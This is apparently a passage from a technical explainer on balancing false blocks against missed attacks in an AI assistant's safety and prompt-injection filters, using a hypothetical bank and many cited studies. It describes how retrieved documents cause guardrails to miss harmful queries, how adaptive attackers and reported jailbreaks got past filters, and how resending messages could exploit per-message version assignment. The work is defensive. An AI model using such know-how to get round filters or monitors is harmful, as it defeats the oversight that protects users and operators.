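| Filter | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests caught |
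|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2 | 87.5% | 78.3% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 59.2% | 57.5% |
| Granite Guardian (3B) | 7.5% | 62.5% |
| WildGuard | 1.7% | 51.7% |
| LLM Guard | 0% | 47.5% |
| Granite Guardian (5B) | 0% | 42.5% |
| Five others, including Azure Content Safety | 0% | 0% |

Llama Guard 2 blocked a larger share of the harmless requests than of the harmful ones, so on this test a block was not evidence of harm. It seems to have reacted to the subject of a request rather than to what the person wanted. On a smaller set based on the rules of the Texas Bar, it blocked every harmless request.

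These rates don't predict how often a filter would block a real law firm's questions, because the harmless items are unusually hard to tell apart from the harmful ones. A language model made them by rewriting harmful items to keep the topic but reverse the intent. This makes the pairs useful for diagnosis, since a filter that does badly on them is probably judging by topic.

The same legal requests also got different verdicts when the filters received a model's answer too. On the Florida items for which a model had written an answer, the filter Aegis Defensive blocked 0.9% of the harmless requests when it received them alone, but 41.1% of the harmless exchanges. Granite Guardian (3B) instead missed more of the harmful items, as its recall dropped from 59.8% to 2.7%. A filter's error rate on a subject therefore depends on how much text the application sends it, and a retrieval assistant can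 send whole documents.

### Retrieved text

She and colleagues tested how retrieved documents affect the verdicts of five guardrails. Three were Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4, and the other two were OpenAI's general-purpose models GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B, which the researchers instructed to act as filters. They collected 6,795 harmful queries from seven public test sets and fetched the five best-matching passages from English Wikipedia for each. Every guardrail judged each query alone and then with its passages. Harmless encyclopedia text doesn't make a harmful request acceptable, so the verdict should have stayed the same.

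Their measure is the flip rate:

flip rate = number of items whose verdict changes / number of items

For an input guardrail g and a query x, the verdict flips if g(x) ≠ g(x with documents). An output guardrail also receives the model's answer y, which is the same both times, so its verdict flips if g(x, y) ≠ g(x with documents, y). Computing the flip rate requires no labels. Where they could, the researchers also counted the flips that turned a correct verdict into a wrong one.

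Across the five guardrails, input verdicts flipped for an average of 10.9% of the harmful queries, with a range of 3% to 24%. On average, 72% of the flips were for the worse. Llama Guard 4 had the highest flip rate, and about nine in ten of its flips made it miss a query it had previously caught. The share of harmful queries that got through rose by an average of 7.3 percentage points.

Eight language models wrote 54,179 answers for the output guardrails to check, and 8.4% of the verdicts flipped. The answers had no safety labels, so the researchers reviewed 150 of the flips and judged that 64% were changes for the worse.

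They then repeated the test with 1,569 harmless queries from XSTest and OR-Bench. About 14% of the input verdicts flipped, more than for the harmful queries, but this time only a third of the flips were errors that blocked a query previously allowed, and the overall false-positive rate fell. If those averages held for a single filter, adding documents would unblock nearly 150 of the harmless queries and newly block a little over 70.

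So harmless documents made input guardrails more likely to return "safe" for both harmful and harmless queries. This means fewer harmless messages are blocked, but more attacks are missed. If the bank's filter behaved like the average one in the study, it would miss about nine attacks a day instead of five, and a team that watched only the false-positive rate would think the filter had improved. The paper suggests two explanations but tests neither: guardrails may associate informative text with safe content, or they may default to "safe" when the input gets complicated.

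Output guardrails showed no such benefit for users. The researchers read 50 flips in answers to harmless queries, and 62% were for the worse.

One document caused most of the flips. Going from one to ten added few more for most guardrails, but it changed the direction of the flips. With one document, 55.1% of Llama Guard 4's input flips on harmful queries were for the worse, and with ten, 94.7% were. Randomly chosen passages also caused input flips, fewer than relevant ones in three of the guardrails and more in the other two.

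Flip rates also varied with the search method and, for output guardrails, with the model that wrote the answers. The main test used BM25, which matches words. When the researchers replaced it with Contriever, which matches by meaning, all five input guardrails flipped less often on harmful queries, but many flips remained. No model's answers produced the fewest flips in every output guardrail. Answers from Gemma-7B, for example, produced the fewest in Llama Guard 2 and 4 but the most in GPT-oss-20B.

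The researchers tried two general remedies, and neither helped much. Letting GPT-oss-120B reason for longer cut its flip rate by about 0.5 percentage points on input and 1.5 on output. When the smaller GPT-oss model reasoned for longer, it ran out of available text before reaching a verdict in about 20% of cases. Prompting the guardrails to ignore retrieved passages reduced flips for three of the five input guardrails and all five output guardrails, but for four of the input guardrails, a larger share of the remaining flips was for the worse.

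The input results matter most for applications that send the assembled prompt to the filter. The passages came from Wikipedia, so other text, such as a bank's fee schedules, could have a weaker or stronger effect.

### Support checks that misfire

*Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) measures how often a support check, which compares an answer with the retrieved documents, is wrong. The researchers used RAGTruth, a collection of model-written answers in which people have marked every unsupported passage. They trained a detector and ran it on 2,700 answers, of which it flagged 916. Of the 1,757 answers with no marked passage, it flagged 176, a false-positive rate of 10%. This result came from the best of five training runs, so a typical run would probably do worse.

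A second check then split the 916 flagged answers into single factual claims and used a language model to compare each claim with the source. The researchers could match 6,921 claims to the human marks. The check flagged 2,584 of these as unsupported, and 1,549 of those flags (60%) were wrong. It found 85.8% of the claims that really were unsupported. The matching was approximate, and all the claims came from answers that the detector had already flagged, so the 60% figure is weak evidence of how the check would do on ordinary answers.

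Changing the threshold helped only a little. The check flagged a claim when the estimated probability that it was supported was below 0.5. Lowering that threshold to 0.1 removed 451 of the 1,549 false alarms but let 83 more unsupported claims through.

False alarms like these can damage a good answer without blocking it. The system in the study deleted or rewrote the claims it flagged, and changed 83.5% of the clean answers that reached it.

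A support check can block a correct answer while working as intended. *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (2026) explains that the check tests whether the evidence supports a statement, not whether the statement is true. Suppose a customer asks about the fee for a transfer abroad, and the search fetches only the page on domestic transfers. The model happens to give the right fee, 1%, but the check blocks the answer because the page doesn't support it. The bank should count this as a false positive, but loosening the check would be the wrong fix.

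The paper also distinguishes between details that are missing from the evidence and details that contradict it. If the bank's log recorded the two cases separately, a run of correct answers blocked for missing evidence would suggest that the search was failing to find it.

### Ordinary documents that read like an attack

Banks write sentences like "Please disregard our previous letter." To an injection detector, that can resemble text telling the model to drop its instructions.

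In *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks*, Ramakrishnan and Balaji (2025) tested a filter on 500 harmless sets of retrieved text. The filter compares each passage with known attacks and with harmless text, and also looks for phrases such as "system prompt" where they don't fit the subject. It flagged 8.2% of the harmless material. The rate fell to 5.7% after adding stricter prompts and a check on the model's answer. Most of the false alarms came from text that contained instructions for ordinary reasons, such as technical documentation describing system commands. The language models in the test date from around 2023, but the 8.2% rate should depend little on the model because the filter examines passages before the model receives them.

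A rate per passage understates the effect on customers. If the bank fetches five passages for each question and the filter wrongly flags 8.2% of passages independently, about 35% of questions would include at least one flagged passage. But in practice the filter tends to give the same page the same result every time. A false alarm on the fee schedule would affect everyone who asks about fees, while one on an archived notice would affect almost nobody. Counting blocks by document should therefore reveal this cause quickly.

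Formatting can make false positives more common. *PIDS-Bench* altered some of its harmless security-related prompts by presenting them as data from a tool, burying them in other text or putting a line resembling a system instruction in front. One detector flagged 38.3% of the full set in its original form and 81.1% of the altered prompts. Another flagged every altered prompt. The researchers designed the changes to preserve the meaning but didn't have annotators confirm this.

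In tests for *PromptSleuth* (2025), defences built on prompt templates flagged every harmless prompt in the medium-difficulty set but missed at least 88% of the attacks. On the hardest set, they flagged 83% to 90% of the harmless prompts. The exact figures deserve some caution because the paper proposes a rival detector and uses its own test.

### Why a tuned rate drifts

The bank's false-positive rate can change even if nobody edits the filter, because the filter's decisions depend on text from other parts of the assistant.

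New kinds of documents are the simplest case. *Can Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Be Detected and Removed?* (2025) trained injection detectors on documents from SQuAD, a question-answering collection. The detectors gave false alarms on at most 0.22% of clean SQuAD documents. But a detector based on Llama 3 8B frequently reported attacks in clean documents from TriviaQA, another collection, whose text is less fluent. A bank that tunes its filter on edited help pages and later adds scanned letters or chat transcripts could have the same problem.

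Replacing the search engine changes which passages accompany a question, and the Contriever test shows that this alone can alter verdicts. Replacing the answering model changes the answers, which can change an output filter's error rate. *Grounding Probes* (2026) explains that changing the answering model also invalidates support checks that use its internal signals, and proposes using signals from a separate, fixed model instead.

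A better answering model can also make a support check look worse. GPT-4 produced unsupported content in 9.3% of its answers on RAGTruth, while weaker models exceeded 50%. Mulakkayala and colleagues measured a 10% false-positive rate and 78.5% recall for their detector. If both rates stayed fixed, a check with those rates would raise about 393 correct alarms and 50 false ones on 1,000 answers from a model that errs half the time. On 1,000 answers from a model that errs 9.3% of the time, it would raise about 73 correct alarms and 91 false ones. False alarms nearly double because there are more good answers to flag by mistake, and they make up more than half of all alarms.

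Updates to the filter also cause drift. When Sharma and colleagues trained their classifiers on every successful attack from an automated system, the classifiers began to block harmless prompts too often, and the researchers had to select the attacks more carefully. An old threshold may not suit a retrained filter. *PIDS-Bench* trained the same detector five times on the same data, changing only the random starting point, and chose the best threshold for each version. The five thresholds ranged from 0.01 to 0.904.

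## Choosing a change that blocks fewer harmless messages

Moving a threshold changes only one number, but replacing a filter requires measuring everything again. The bank can compare changes this different by how many fewer harmless messages each one blocks for every extra attack it lets through.

### Moving the threshold

Suppose the bank raises its threshold, which lowers the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.3% and recall from 90% to 80%. The filter now blocks about 300 harmless messages a day instead of 1,000, and catches 40 of the 50 attacks instead of 45. Since the change lets through 700 more harmless messages and five more attacks, it is worthwhile only if a missed attack does the bank less harm than 140 false blocks.

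With b as the share of messages that are malicious, the general formula is:

break-even cost of a missed attack, in false blocks = (1 − b) × fall in false-positive rate / (b × fall in recall)

The result depends heavily on b, which the bank knows only roughly. The break-even point is 70 false blocks if one message in 1,000 is malicious and 700 if one in 10,000 is.

Suppose that one in five blocked customers phones the bank and that each call costs $5. A false block then costs about $1, and the new threshold is worthwhile if the average missed attack costs less than $140. An attempt to make the assistant write a rude poem probably costs less than that, while one that exposes another customer's account costs far more. If the filter scores each category separately, the bank should loosen the threshold only for the first kind of attack. It should also account for attacks that the filter misses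 but the answering model refuses. If the model refused three in four of these, the new threshold would be worthwhile as long as the average successful attack cost less than $560.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes how Google DeepMind weighed false positives against missed attacks. The team trained probes, small classifiers that use a language model's internal signals, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. It chose the threshold with the lowest weighted error, giving false positives on ordinary traffic a weight of 50, missed attacks a weight of 5, and false positives on harmless security questions that resemble attacks a weight of 2. The last weight was low because the team considered occasional errors on those questions acceptable.

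These weights apply to rates. The bank has about 2,000 harmless messages for every malicious one, so a weighting of 50 to 5 would make one missed attack count as much as about 200 false blocks. By that standard the bank should reject the new threshold, which prevents only 140 false blocks for each additional attack it misses.

### Why the threshold may not go where the bank wants it

Some commercial filters offer only a low, medium or high setting, and none of the three may give a false-positive rate near 0.3%. Filters built on general-purpose language models can have a similar problem because they use few distinct scores. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) reports an example in which models rated how likely emails were to be phishing, on a scale from 0 to 1. Across nearly 40,000 emails, Claude Sonnet 4 used only 11 different scores and GPT-4o used 10, while BERT, a small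 trained classifier, used 1,176.

The researchers wanted to flag at most 1% of legitimate emails. With a threshold tuned on one set of emails, Claude flagged 4.0% of the legitimate ones in another set. A stricter threshold reduced that to 0.8%, but recall fell from 93.8% to 87.5%. For GPT-4o, the stricter threshold cut false positives from 1.5% to 0.1% and recall from 88.7% to 56.4%. Rescaling the scores made no difference because it can't separate emails with the same score.

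Finer scores helped. When the researchers let GPT-4o's answers vary and averaged three runs, they got 105 different scores. At a false-positive rate of about 0.5%, recall was 73.2% with averaging, compared with 28.5% for a single run in which answers could vary. Averaging requires three model calls for every email.

The stricter thresholds came from conformal calibration, a method that compares each new item with n harmless examples:

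p = (1 + number of harmless examples that score at least as high) / (n + 1)

The filter blocks a message when p is at or below the target rate. With 2,000 harmless examples and a target of 0.3%, it blocks a message only if at most five of the examples score at least as high as it does. On average, the false-positive rate then stays at or below the target, provided that new harmless messages resemble the examples. The method does not guarantee any particular recall. It also needs at least 333 examples for a target of 0.3% and 999 for 0.1%.

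A filter can also classify well and still give misleading scores. Scores are well calibrated if, for instance, 90% of messages with a harmfulness score of 0.9 are in fact harmful. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the most accurate filters, but their confidence scores were less reliable. Scores can be even less reliable in filters that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, Na (2026) examined one such filter for text and images and found that 99.8% of its scores were at 0 or 1. When Na restricted it to a 1% false-positive rate, it kept only about a tenth of its recall. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) also reports, more generally, that reasoning improves overall accuracy but can reduce recall when false positives must be very rare.

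### Adding exceptions

Exceptions work well for harmless text that comes up often. If one sentence causes 200 false blocks a day, exempting it would remove a fifth of the bank's false blocks and should let through almost no attacks. The bank can also exempt a fee schedule that keeps setting off the injection check.

An exception should match the whole message. If the bank exempts any message that contains a certain phrase, an attacker can add the phrase to an attack. An exception for a document should likewise cover one exact version, because otherwise later edits go unchecked. Exceptions don't help with questions that customers word differently each time, and when the list is long, somebody has to remove the ones that no longer apply.

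### Rewriting the policy

When the filter is a language model that reads a written policy, the bank can change the filter's behaviour by editing the policy. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where this might help, in which an OpenAI filter flagged a harmless question about investment products because it treated a general overview as unqualified financial advice. The bank could add a rule that the assistant may explain a product but may not recommend one, with an example of each.

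But a more detailed policy can also block more harmless messages. In *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025) tested four language models with a short list of forbidden categories, then with a longer policy that defined each category and gave examples. With the longer policy, Mistral Large's F1 score (where 1 is perfect) rose from 0.78 to 0.93 on a set of disguised attacks but fell from 0.95 to 0.88 on harmless prompts that sound dangerous. If every prompt in the second set is harmless, as its description suggests, the share of false blocks rose from about 9% to 21%. The other three models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, showed the same pattern, with smaller changes.

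The longer policy mostly spelled out what was forbidden, which may be why all four models became stricter. A bank that blocks too many harmless messages should probably use any extra text in its policy to describe what is allowed.

### Describing the permitted tasks

Uber's filter, Persona Guardrail, takes this idea further. Its policy lists the tasks an assistant is meant to do, and the filter blocks requests that match none of them. A language model drafts the list from the assistant's code and product requirements. The filter then runs in shadow mode, and Uber adds to the list legitimate requests the draft left out.

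Pal and colleagues tested the approach on 2,000 messages and answers written for four assistants, one of them for banking. The same model judged every item, and only its instructions changed:

| Instructions | Wrongly approved, of 996 | Wrongly blocked, of 1,004 |
|---|---|---|
| General description of the assistant | 249 (25.0%) | 37 (3.7%) |
| List of permitted tasks | 99 (9.9%) | 37 (3.7%) |
| The same list, refined once | 47 (4.7%) | 36 (3.6%) |
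| Refined list plus a list of forbidden requests | 20 (2.0%) | 82 (8.2%) |

The researchers refined the list by studying its errors and rewording entries that were too broad or unclear. To check that they weren't just tuning it to the test, they split the data into three parts and scored each version on a part they hadn't used to write it. Wrong approvals fell from 11.5% to 5.1% and then 2.7%. False blocks showed no clear trend, going from 4.8% to 2.7% and then 3.9%.

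The list of permitted tasks helped the filter catch more of the messages it should block, but it barely changed the number of harmless messages blocked. Most of the improvement was on off-topic requests, where detection rose from 57.3% to 93.5%. Detection of attacks rose only from 92.6% to 97.0%. A bank that adopts such a list to reduce false blocks would have to rely on the improved detection to loosen another safeguard, such as a separate attack filter with a high false-positive rate.

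Adding the list of forbidden requests would do the bank more harm than good. It raised detection of attacks from 97.0% to 99.2%, or about one more attack a day out of 50. At the benchmark's rates, it would also block about 4,600 more harmless messages. Pal and colleagues suggest that overlapping lists give the model conflicting evidence, and Uber's process is meant to remove such overlaps.

The filter wrongly blocked 0.8% of harmless items for the travel assistant and 6.4% for the banking assistant. The banking figure is probably about 16 items out of 250, so the true rate could easily be 4% or 10%.

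The bank needs to decide whether to approve messages that combine a permitted request with a forbidden or off-topic one. The filter blocked 92.2% of these messages, so a customer who asks for a balance and a joke in the same message could get neither. If the policy is to approve them for their legitimate part, these blocks count as false, and the overall rate of false blocks rises from 3.6% to 17.1%.

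The list also needs protecting, because when Uber had several language models attack the filter, they did best when they had the exact list. Even then, the filter blocked over 85% of the strongest model's attacks. But the attacking models refused to write between 17% and 71% of the opening attacks, so a determined person might do better.

Uber reports a false-block rate below 1% and a wrong-approval rate below 2% in production, but gives no sample sizes or confidence intervals, so these figures are weaker evidence than the benchmark counts. A lower rate in production is still plausible because the benchmark contains many unusual requests.

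### Adding a slower check for flagged messages

The bank can send flagged messages to a slower, more careful check and block them only if both checks agree. *Agentic Security* (2026) sets out the arithmetic. If the two checks err independently, their rates multiply:

combined false-positive rate = f₁ × f₂

combined recall = r₁ × r₂

Suppose the slow check confirms 95% of the attacks it receives and wrongly confirms 20% of the harmless messages. The bank's false-positive rate falls from 1% to 0.2%, and recall falls from 90% to 85.5%. Each day, the bank blocks 800 fewer harmless messages and lets through about two more attacks. That is roughly 350 fewer harmless messages blocked for each additional attack let through, compared with 140 for the threshold change.

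The calculation relies on the two checks making different mistakes. *Agentic Security* warns that they often don't when they use the same family of language model, and that two prompts to one model amount to "one detector with extra latency". If the slow check repeats the filter's mistakes and wrongly confirms 60% of the harmless messages, the bank still blocks 600 a day. Possible remedies include using a model from another developer and giving the slow check more evidence. For example, the question "And if I send it abroad?" is ambiguous on its own, but much less so if the check also receives the earlier question about transfer fees.

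The average delay can be small. *CT0* (2026) timed a fast check that sent only its uncertain cases to a slow one. For phishing, it sent 7 of 1,000 cases to the slow check, and the average time was 65 milliseconds, compared with 635 for the slow check alone. In a review of computer code, it sent 89 of 251, and the average rose to 335 milliseconds, compared with 616 for the slow check alone. A message that needs both checks takes longer than one that goes straight to the slow check. At the bank, about 1,045 customers a day would wait longer, but most of them would otherwise have received a refusal.

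A slow check can also look for attacks that the filter would miss. In Google DeepMind's version, the probe passes messages with low scores, blocks those with high scores and sends the rest to a language model. Kramár and colleagues found that consulting Gemini 2.5 Flash for about 8% of cases gave a lower weighted error than using either the probe or Gemini alone, although the uncertainty ranges were wide and overlapped. Anthropic also uses a two-stage design. If the bank sent 8% of its traffic to the slow check, it would pay for 8,000 slow checks a day instead of 1,045.

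The range of scores treated as uncertain has to be narrow enough that most messages skip the slow check. *UniGuard* (2026) tested a rule that defers uncertain cases to a person or a stronger model, and found that a filter with poorly calibrated scores would defer most cases. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) describes a toxic-language filter with a threshold of 0.15. Every score within 0.15 of that threshold went to the slow check. That range, from 0 to 0.30, includes most harmless messages, so most cases were checked twice and average time rose from 59 to 75 milliseconds.

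Filters that reason in writing may work better as the slow check than as the only filter. Their all-or-nothing scores matter less once another filter has cleared most harmless messages, and few customers have to wait for their verdicts. The one Na examined took about ten seconds per verdict, while Na's own filter, which doesn't write out its reasoning, took 68 milliseconds. Na recommends reserving written reasoning for prompts whose intent is truly ambiguous.

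The gap in speed may not last. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) describes a filter trained to imitate a reasoning filter without writing out the reasoning. This cut the time per message from 9.8 seconds to 0.5, or to 0.07 for the verdict alone. The new filter's F1 score was higher than the original's on two of three test sets, by 0.8 and 1.4 points, and 0.2 points lower on the third.

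### Replacing or retraining the filter

A different model may make fewer errors of both kinds, but it has to be fast enough. Uber's limit of 0.1 seconds for 90% of calls ruled out models hosted by OpenAI and Anthropic, because the network and their servers added too much delay. Uber therefore compared models that it could run itself:

| Model | Legitimate requests approved | General attacks approved | Median time |
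|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49–67% | 11% | 81 ms |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77–84% | 12% | 168 ms |
| Qwen3-8B | 85–93% | 7% | 170 ms |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 96–99% | 7% | 150 ms |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (chosen) | 99–100% | 15% | 95 ms |

The chosen model is much larger than Qwen3-8B but faster, because it uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token. It also let through more attacks than any other model in the comparison. It approved 99% of randomly sampled legitimate requests, compared with 96% for Qwen3-VL-30B. With the bank's traffic, choosing it would block about 3,000 fewer harmless messages a day and let through four more attacks, or 750 fewer blocked messages per additional attack.

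The median of 95 milliseconds left little room under a limit that 90% of calls had to meet, so Uber also changed how it runs the model. About 93% of the text in each call is the same instructions and policy, so the servers save the results of processing that part and reuse them. In a later test with 5 to 50 calls a second, 90% of calls finished within 57 to 61 milliseconds, excluding network time. The slowest 1% took more than 100 milliseconds once the load reached 30 calls a second. The bank averages just over one message a second, so it could meet the same limit with less equipment.

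Part of that speed comes from Uber's cap on prompt length. A retrieval assistant that sends whole documents to its filter would reach the same cap more often, so a fast filter with a short limit could create more false blocks than it removes.

Retraining can fit a filter to the bank's own customers, but it needs labelled examples and has to be repeated as the assistant changes. Pal and colleagues rejected a fine-tuned classifier partly for this reason. More training data or a larger model may not help. In the *TRACE* tests, the 8-billion-parameter version of the PolyGuard filter scored 91.2 on prompts, compared with 83.5 for the half-billion version. But two versions of another filter, YuFeng-XGuard, both scored about 88 despite a similar size ratio.

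A new filter needs its own threshold, just as a retrained one does. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (2026) compared six models that decide when software should offer a user help. The threshold that gave a 2% false-alarm rate differed more than threefold across the models, and one model lost 28 F1 points when it ran at another model's threshold. Bista and colleagues recommend collecting fresh harmless examples after every update and setting the threshold again before release.

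### Answering more cautiously instead of blocking

The assistant can give a limited answer to a flagged message instead of refusing it. If a customer asks how criminals clone cards, the assistant could explain how to spot and report a cloned card, using only the bank's public pages and without access to any account. That answer would help a worried customer without teaching a criminal much.

Bista and colleagues propose graded responses of this kind for suspicious email. Their system automatically blocks an email when p, the calibrated value from the formula above, is 0.005 or lower. It sends emails with values up to 0.01 to a specialist and those with values up to 0.10 to an analyst, and lets the rest pass. With the bank's traffic, this would still automatically block up to 500 harmless messages a day and send up to 9,500 more to staff, who would need up to about 79 hours a day to read them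 at 30 seconds each. A cautious automatic answer is more realistic for a chat assistant, and customers wouldn't have to wait for staff.

The bank has to write and test these answers, and some attackers will get a reply where they used to get a refusal. The bank also has to count cautious answers separately. Otherwise its false-positive rate could fall to 0.3% while 700 customers a day still don't get what they asked for.

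Another option is to let the model start answering and stop it if the text becomes harmful. At the threshold Na chose for early stopping, Na's filter checked after every sentence and stopped 95% of harmful answers before they finished, but it also cut off 28.5% of harmless ones. Requiring stronger signs of harm before stopping an answer would interrupt fewer customers but miss more harmful text.

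### Is the trade-off a law?

Kumar and colleagues propose a "no free lunch" hypothesis that any attempt to reduce the harm that gets past a guardrail will make the assistant slower or less useful, or block more harmless content. The researchers work for Enkrypt AI, which sells guardrails, and they included the company's product in their tests.

Adjusting a single filter's threshold involves a trade-off between missed attacks and false blocks, because an adjustment that lowers false positives can never raise recall.

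The paper's results contradict the hypothesis when filters are compared with each other. Kuamr and colleagues ran 22 filters and filter settings on ten test sets, five of attacks and five of mostly ordinary or harmless prompts. Enkrypt's product beat one from Guardrails AI on all ten and was about seven times faster. Enkrypt produced that comparison itself, but the same tables also compare two models it doesn't sell. With instructions to reason step by step, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored higher than Mistral Large on all ten sets and was slightly faster on average. In both cases, switching to the better option would have sacrificed nothing that the study measured.

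Similarly, Uber's refined list of permitted tasks cut wrong approvals by four-fifths with the same model and almost the same number of false blocks.

The 18 filters in *TRACE* also differ too much for a single trade-off to explain. Llama Guard 2 and ShieldGemma blocked a much larger share of safe content than they missed of unsafe content, while Llama Guard 4 and WildGuard did the opposite. PolyGuard's larger version did fairly well on both counts for prompts, missing 9.6% of the unsafe ones and blocking 9.1% of the safe ones, but its F1 score fell from 91.2 to 4.6 when attackers disguised prompts with a cipher or another encoding. PolyGuard would also still block about 9,100 harmless messages a day at the bank if the same rate applied. The bank's rate may differ, since the safe prompts came from general chatbot conversations, and Wu and colleagues took most of their labels from a vote among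 three language models.

Even the best single-message filter can't distinguish a harmless message from an attack when the wording is identical. Suppose 100 people send the bank the same question about cloned cards, and one of them is a criminal. The filter has to treat all 100 messages alike, so it either blocks 99 harmless messages or misses one attack. A filter can do better only with information that the message doesn't contain, such as what the person asked earlier in the conversation.

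## Testing and releasing the change

Suppose the bank chooses the slower second check for flagged messages. It expects this to cut false blocks from 1,000 a day to 200 and to let through about two more attacks, but both figures depend on guesses about how often the slow check is right. The bank can test those guesses on old messages, on stored attacks and in shadow mode. It can then ask for approval and release the change to a few customers first. Pal and colleagues describe a similar process at Uber, except that a person reviews each new policy before it enters shadow mode.

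Uber also keeps the new version fixed from shadow mode onwards. Anyone who wants to edit it has to make a copy and restart testing with that copy from the first tests. Otherwise the test results would be for a version that no customer ever gets.

### Replaying old traffic

The bank first runs the new version on messages it has already stored. The slow check receives only what the fast filter flagged, so a week's replay covers only about 7,300 of the 700,000 messages. If the estimates are right, the slow check will release about 5,600 of them. A replay quickly exposes gross mistakes, such as a check that releases almost nothing, and shows which topics benefit.

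Test results will look too good if the people who designed the change have already studied the test messages. Pal and colleagues therefore divide their examples before anyone starts refining a policy, using some to find problems and others only for testing. They keep near-duplicates, related conversations and variants from one attack campaign in the same group. They test each new policy on clear-cut cases, on attacks and difficult borderline cases, and on a sample of live traffic. The policy must meet preset thresholds on all of them, so a large improvement on ordinary messages can't make up for much worse results on attacks. *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* similarly advises against merging precision and recall into one score, because false blocks and missed violations have different consequences.

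Labelling the messages takes longer than the computing, which takes hours. About 16 of the 5,600 released messages would be attacks. If people labelled a random 400, they would find about one, which is consistent with anything from almost no extra missed attacks to 11 a day. Labelling all 5,600 would give a usable count, but at 30 seconds each it would take one person about 47 hours, more than a working week.

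The bank also needs to have kept the messages. When Anthropic launched its language model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it began keeping all traffic on the model for 30 days, including that of business customers, partly to help find false positives. If the filter receives retrieved text, the bank needs the original passages too, since searching today's documents could return different passages and change the filter's verdicts.

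### Rerunning stored attacks

Suppose the bank has stored 300 attacks from past incidents and tests, and its current filter catches 270. The standard error of that 90% recall is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 300), or 1.7 percentage points, so the 95% confidence margin is about 3.4 points either way. On the bank's traffic, the filter could therefore miss three to seven attacks a day.

Running both versions on the same attacks gives a more precise comparison. If the slow check wrongly releases 13 of the 270, recall falls to 85.7%. The true drop is then probably between 2 and 7 percentage points, or one to four more missed attacks a day.

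These margins assume that the 300 attacks are independent, but stored attacks are often variants of one another. Pal and colleagues filled in templates to create the attacks for their benchmark, because the language model that wrote many of the other test messages refused to write them. The resulting 257 user messages belong to six families of attack. If the bank's 300 attacks were ten variants each of 30 ideas, and the filter treated all variants of an idea alike, the bank would have only 30 independent results, and the margin would grow from 3.4 points to nearly 11.

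A bigger weakness is that stored attacks don't adapt to the new filter. A real attacker who gets blocked can try something else, and a filter tuned on the stored attacks may do much worse on new ones. Tests by people who can adapt also leave gaps. Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for ways around its filters. In more than 1,000 hours, they found no universal jailbreak (a prompt that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour), but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test.

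The US government learned of a narrower bypass within three days of the launch. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic considered the bypass minor because weaker models could do the same. Still, if 1,000 hours of skilled attacks left this bypass open, a bank should expect much less assurance from testing with 300 fixed prompts.

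The rerun takes minutes, but writing fresh attacks against the new version takes skilled people much longer, and a team in a hurry may be tempted to skip that work.

### Running in shadow mode

Running the new version on live messages without enforcing its decisions can reveal crashes and delays under real load, as well as problems with text missing from the stored sample.

*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a monitor that checks the output of AI agents for plausible-looking failures. One rule treated repeated boilerplate as a sign of fabricated content. On its first day in shadow mode, the rule misfired on a star-rating field that about ten sources repeated for good reason. If it had been active, it would have raised the same false alarm every day. The developers' stored tests had included only four harmless cases, none of which revealed the problem. The same day, the developers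 changed the rule to distinguish repeated ratings from repeated descriptive sentences and reran the tests.

The monitor then raised no alarms for 26 days. This is encouraging, but it could still raise a false alarm on up to 11% of days, and a period without alarms provides no evidence about which failures it would catch.

Shadow mode takes time because some kinds of traffic are rare. If the bank sends out statements once a month and customers then ask unusual questions, a week in shadow mode has only about a one-in-four chance of including the day they go out. When the bank tests a new output guardrail, the old input filter still blocks some messages before the assistant answers them, so the bank has to generate those answers privately to include them in the test.

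### Getting approval

Security, legal and product staff can find problems that don't appear in an error rate. For example, a lawyer might notice that a newly permitted answer about loans counts as regulated advice, or a security analyst might know that criminals are using a question the new version would allow.

Some of these reviews examine the whole assistant. The UK's Government Digital Service runs GOV.UK Chat, a retrieval assistant that answers from government guidance. The government's record for *GOV.UK Chat* lists red-team tests and a data protection impact assessment, which examines the risks to people's personal data. *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2026) reports that the team also consulted content designers and legal advisers about the guardrails.

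Approval can take longer than the tests. If a committee meets every two weeks, a finished change waits a week on average, and a change the committee sends back waits at least two more. Three such committees in sequence would triple the average wait. The bank can shorten approval by agreeing in advance what results would be good enough, so that reviewers don't have to debate how many missed attacks are acceptable once the results arrive. Uber sets such thresholds for security, usefulness, reliability and speed, but still requires a person to review every version before it goes live.

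### Releasing to a few customers first

The bank can then enforce the new version for a small group, a step engineers call a canary release. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends starting with 5% to 10% of traffic and watching it for 24 to 48 hours. Testing beforehand isn't enough because, as *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) explains, a fix can do well on a curated set and still fail on unusual real documents.

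On 5% of the bank's traffic, the new version should block about 10 harmless messages a day, compared with 50 for the old one. Two days are enough to confirm an improvement that large. The bank also gets its first evidence of how customers respond to the newly allowed answers.

The same two days provide almost no evidence about recall. The group would send about five attacks, and the expected number of misses would rise only from 0.5 to 0.7. Harm can also come to light weeks later, when a customer notices a payment they didn't make. A canary release with no reported problems is therefore good evidence that the change hasn't broken the assistant, but only weak evidence that the change is safe.

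The bank should assign each customer to either the old or the new version, rather than assigning each message separately. If each message went to a random version, an attacker could resend a blocked message until it reached the more permissive one.

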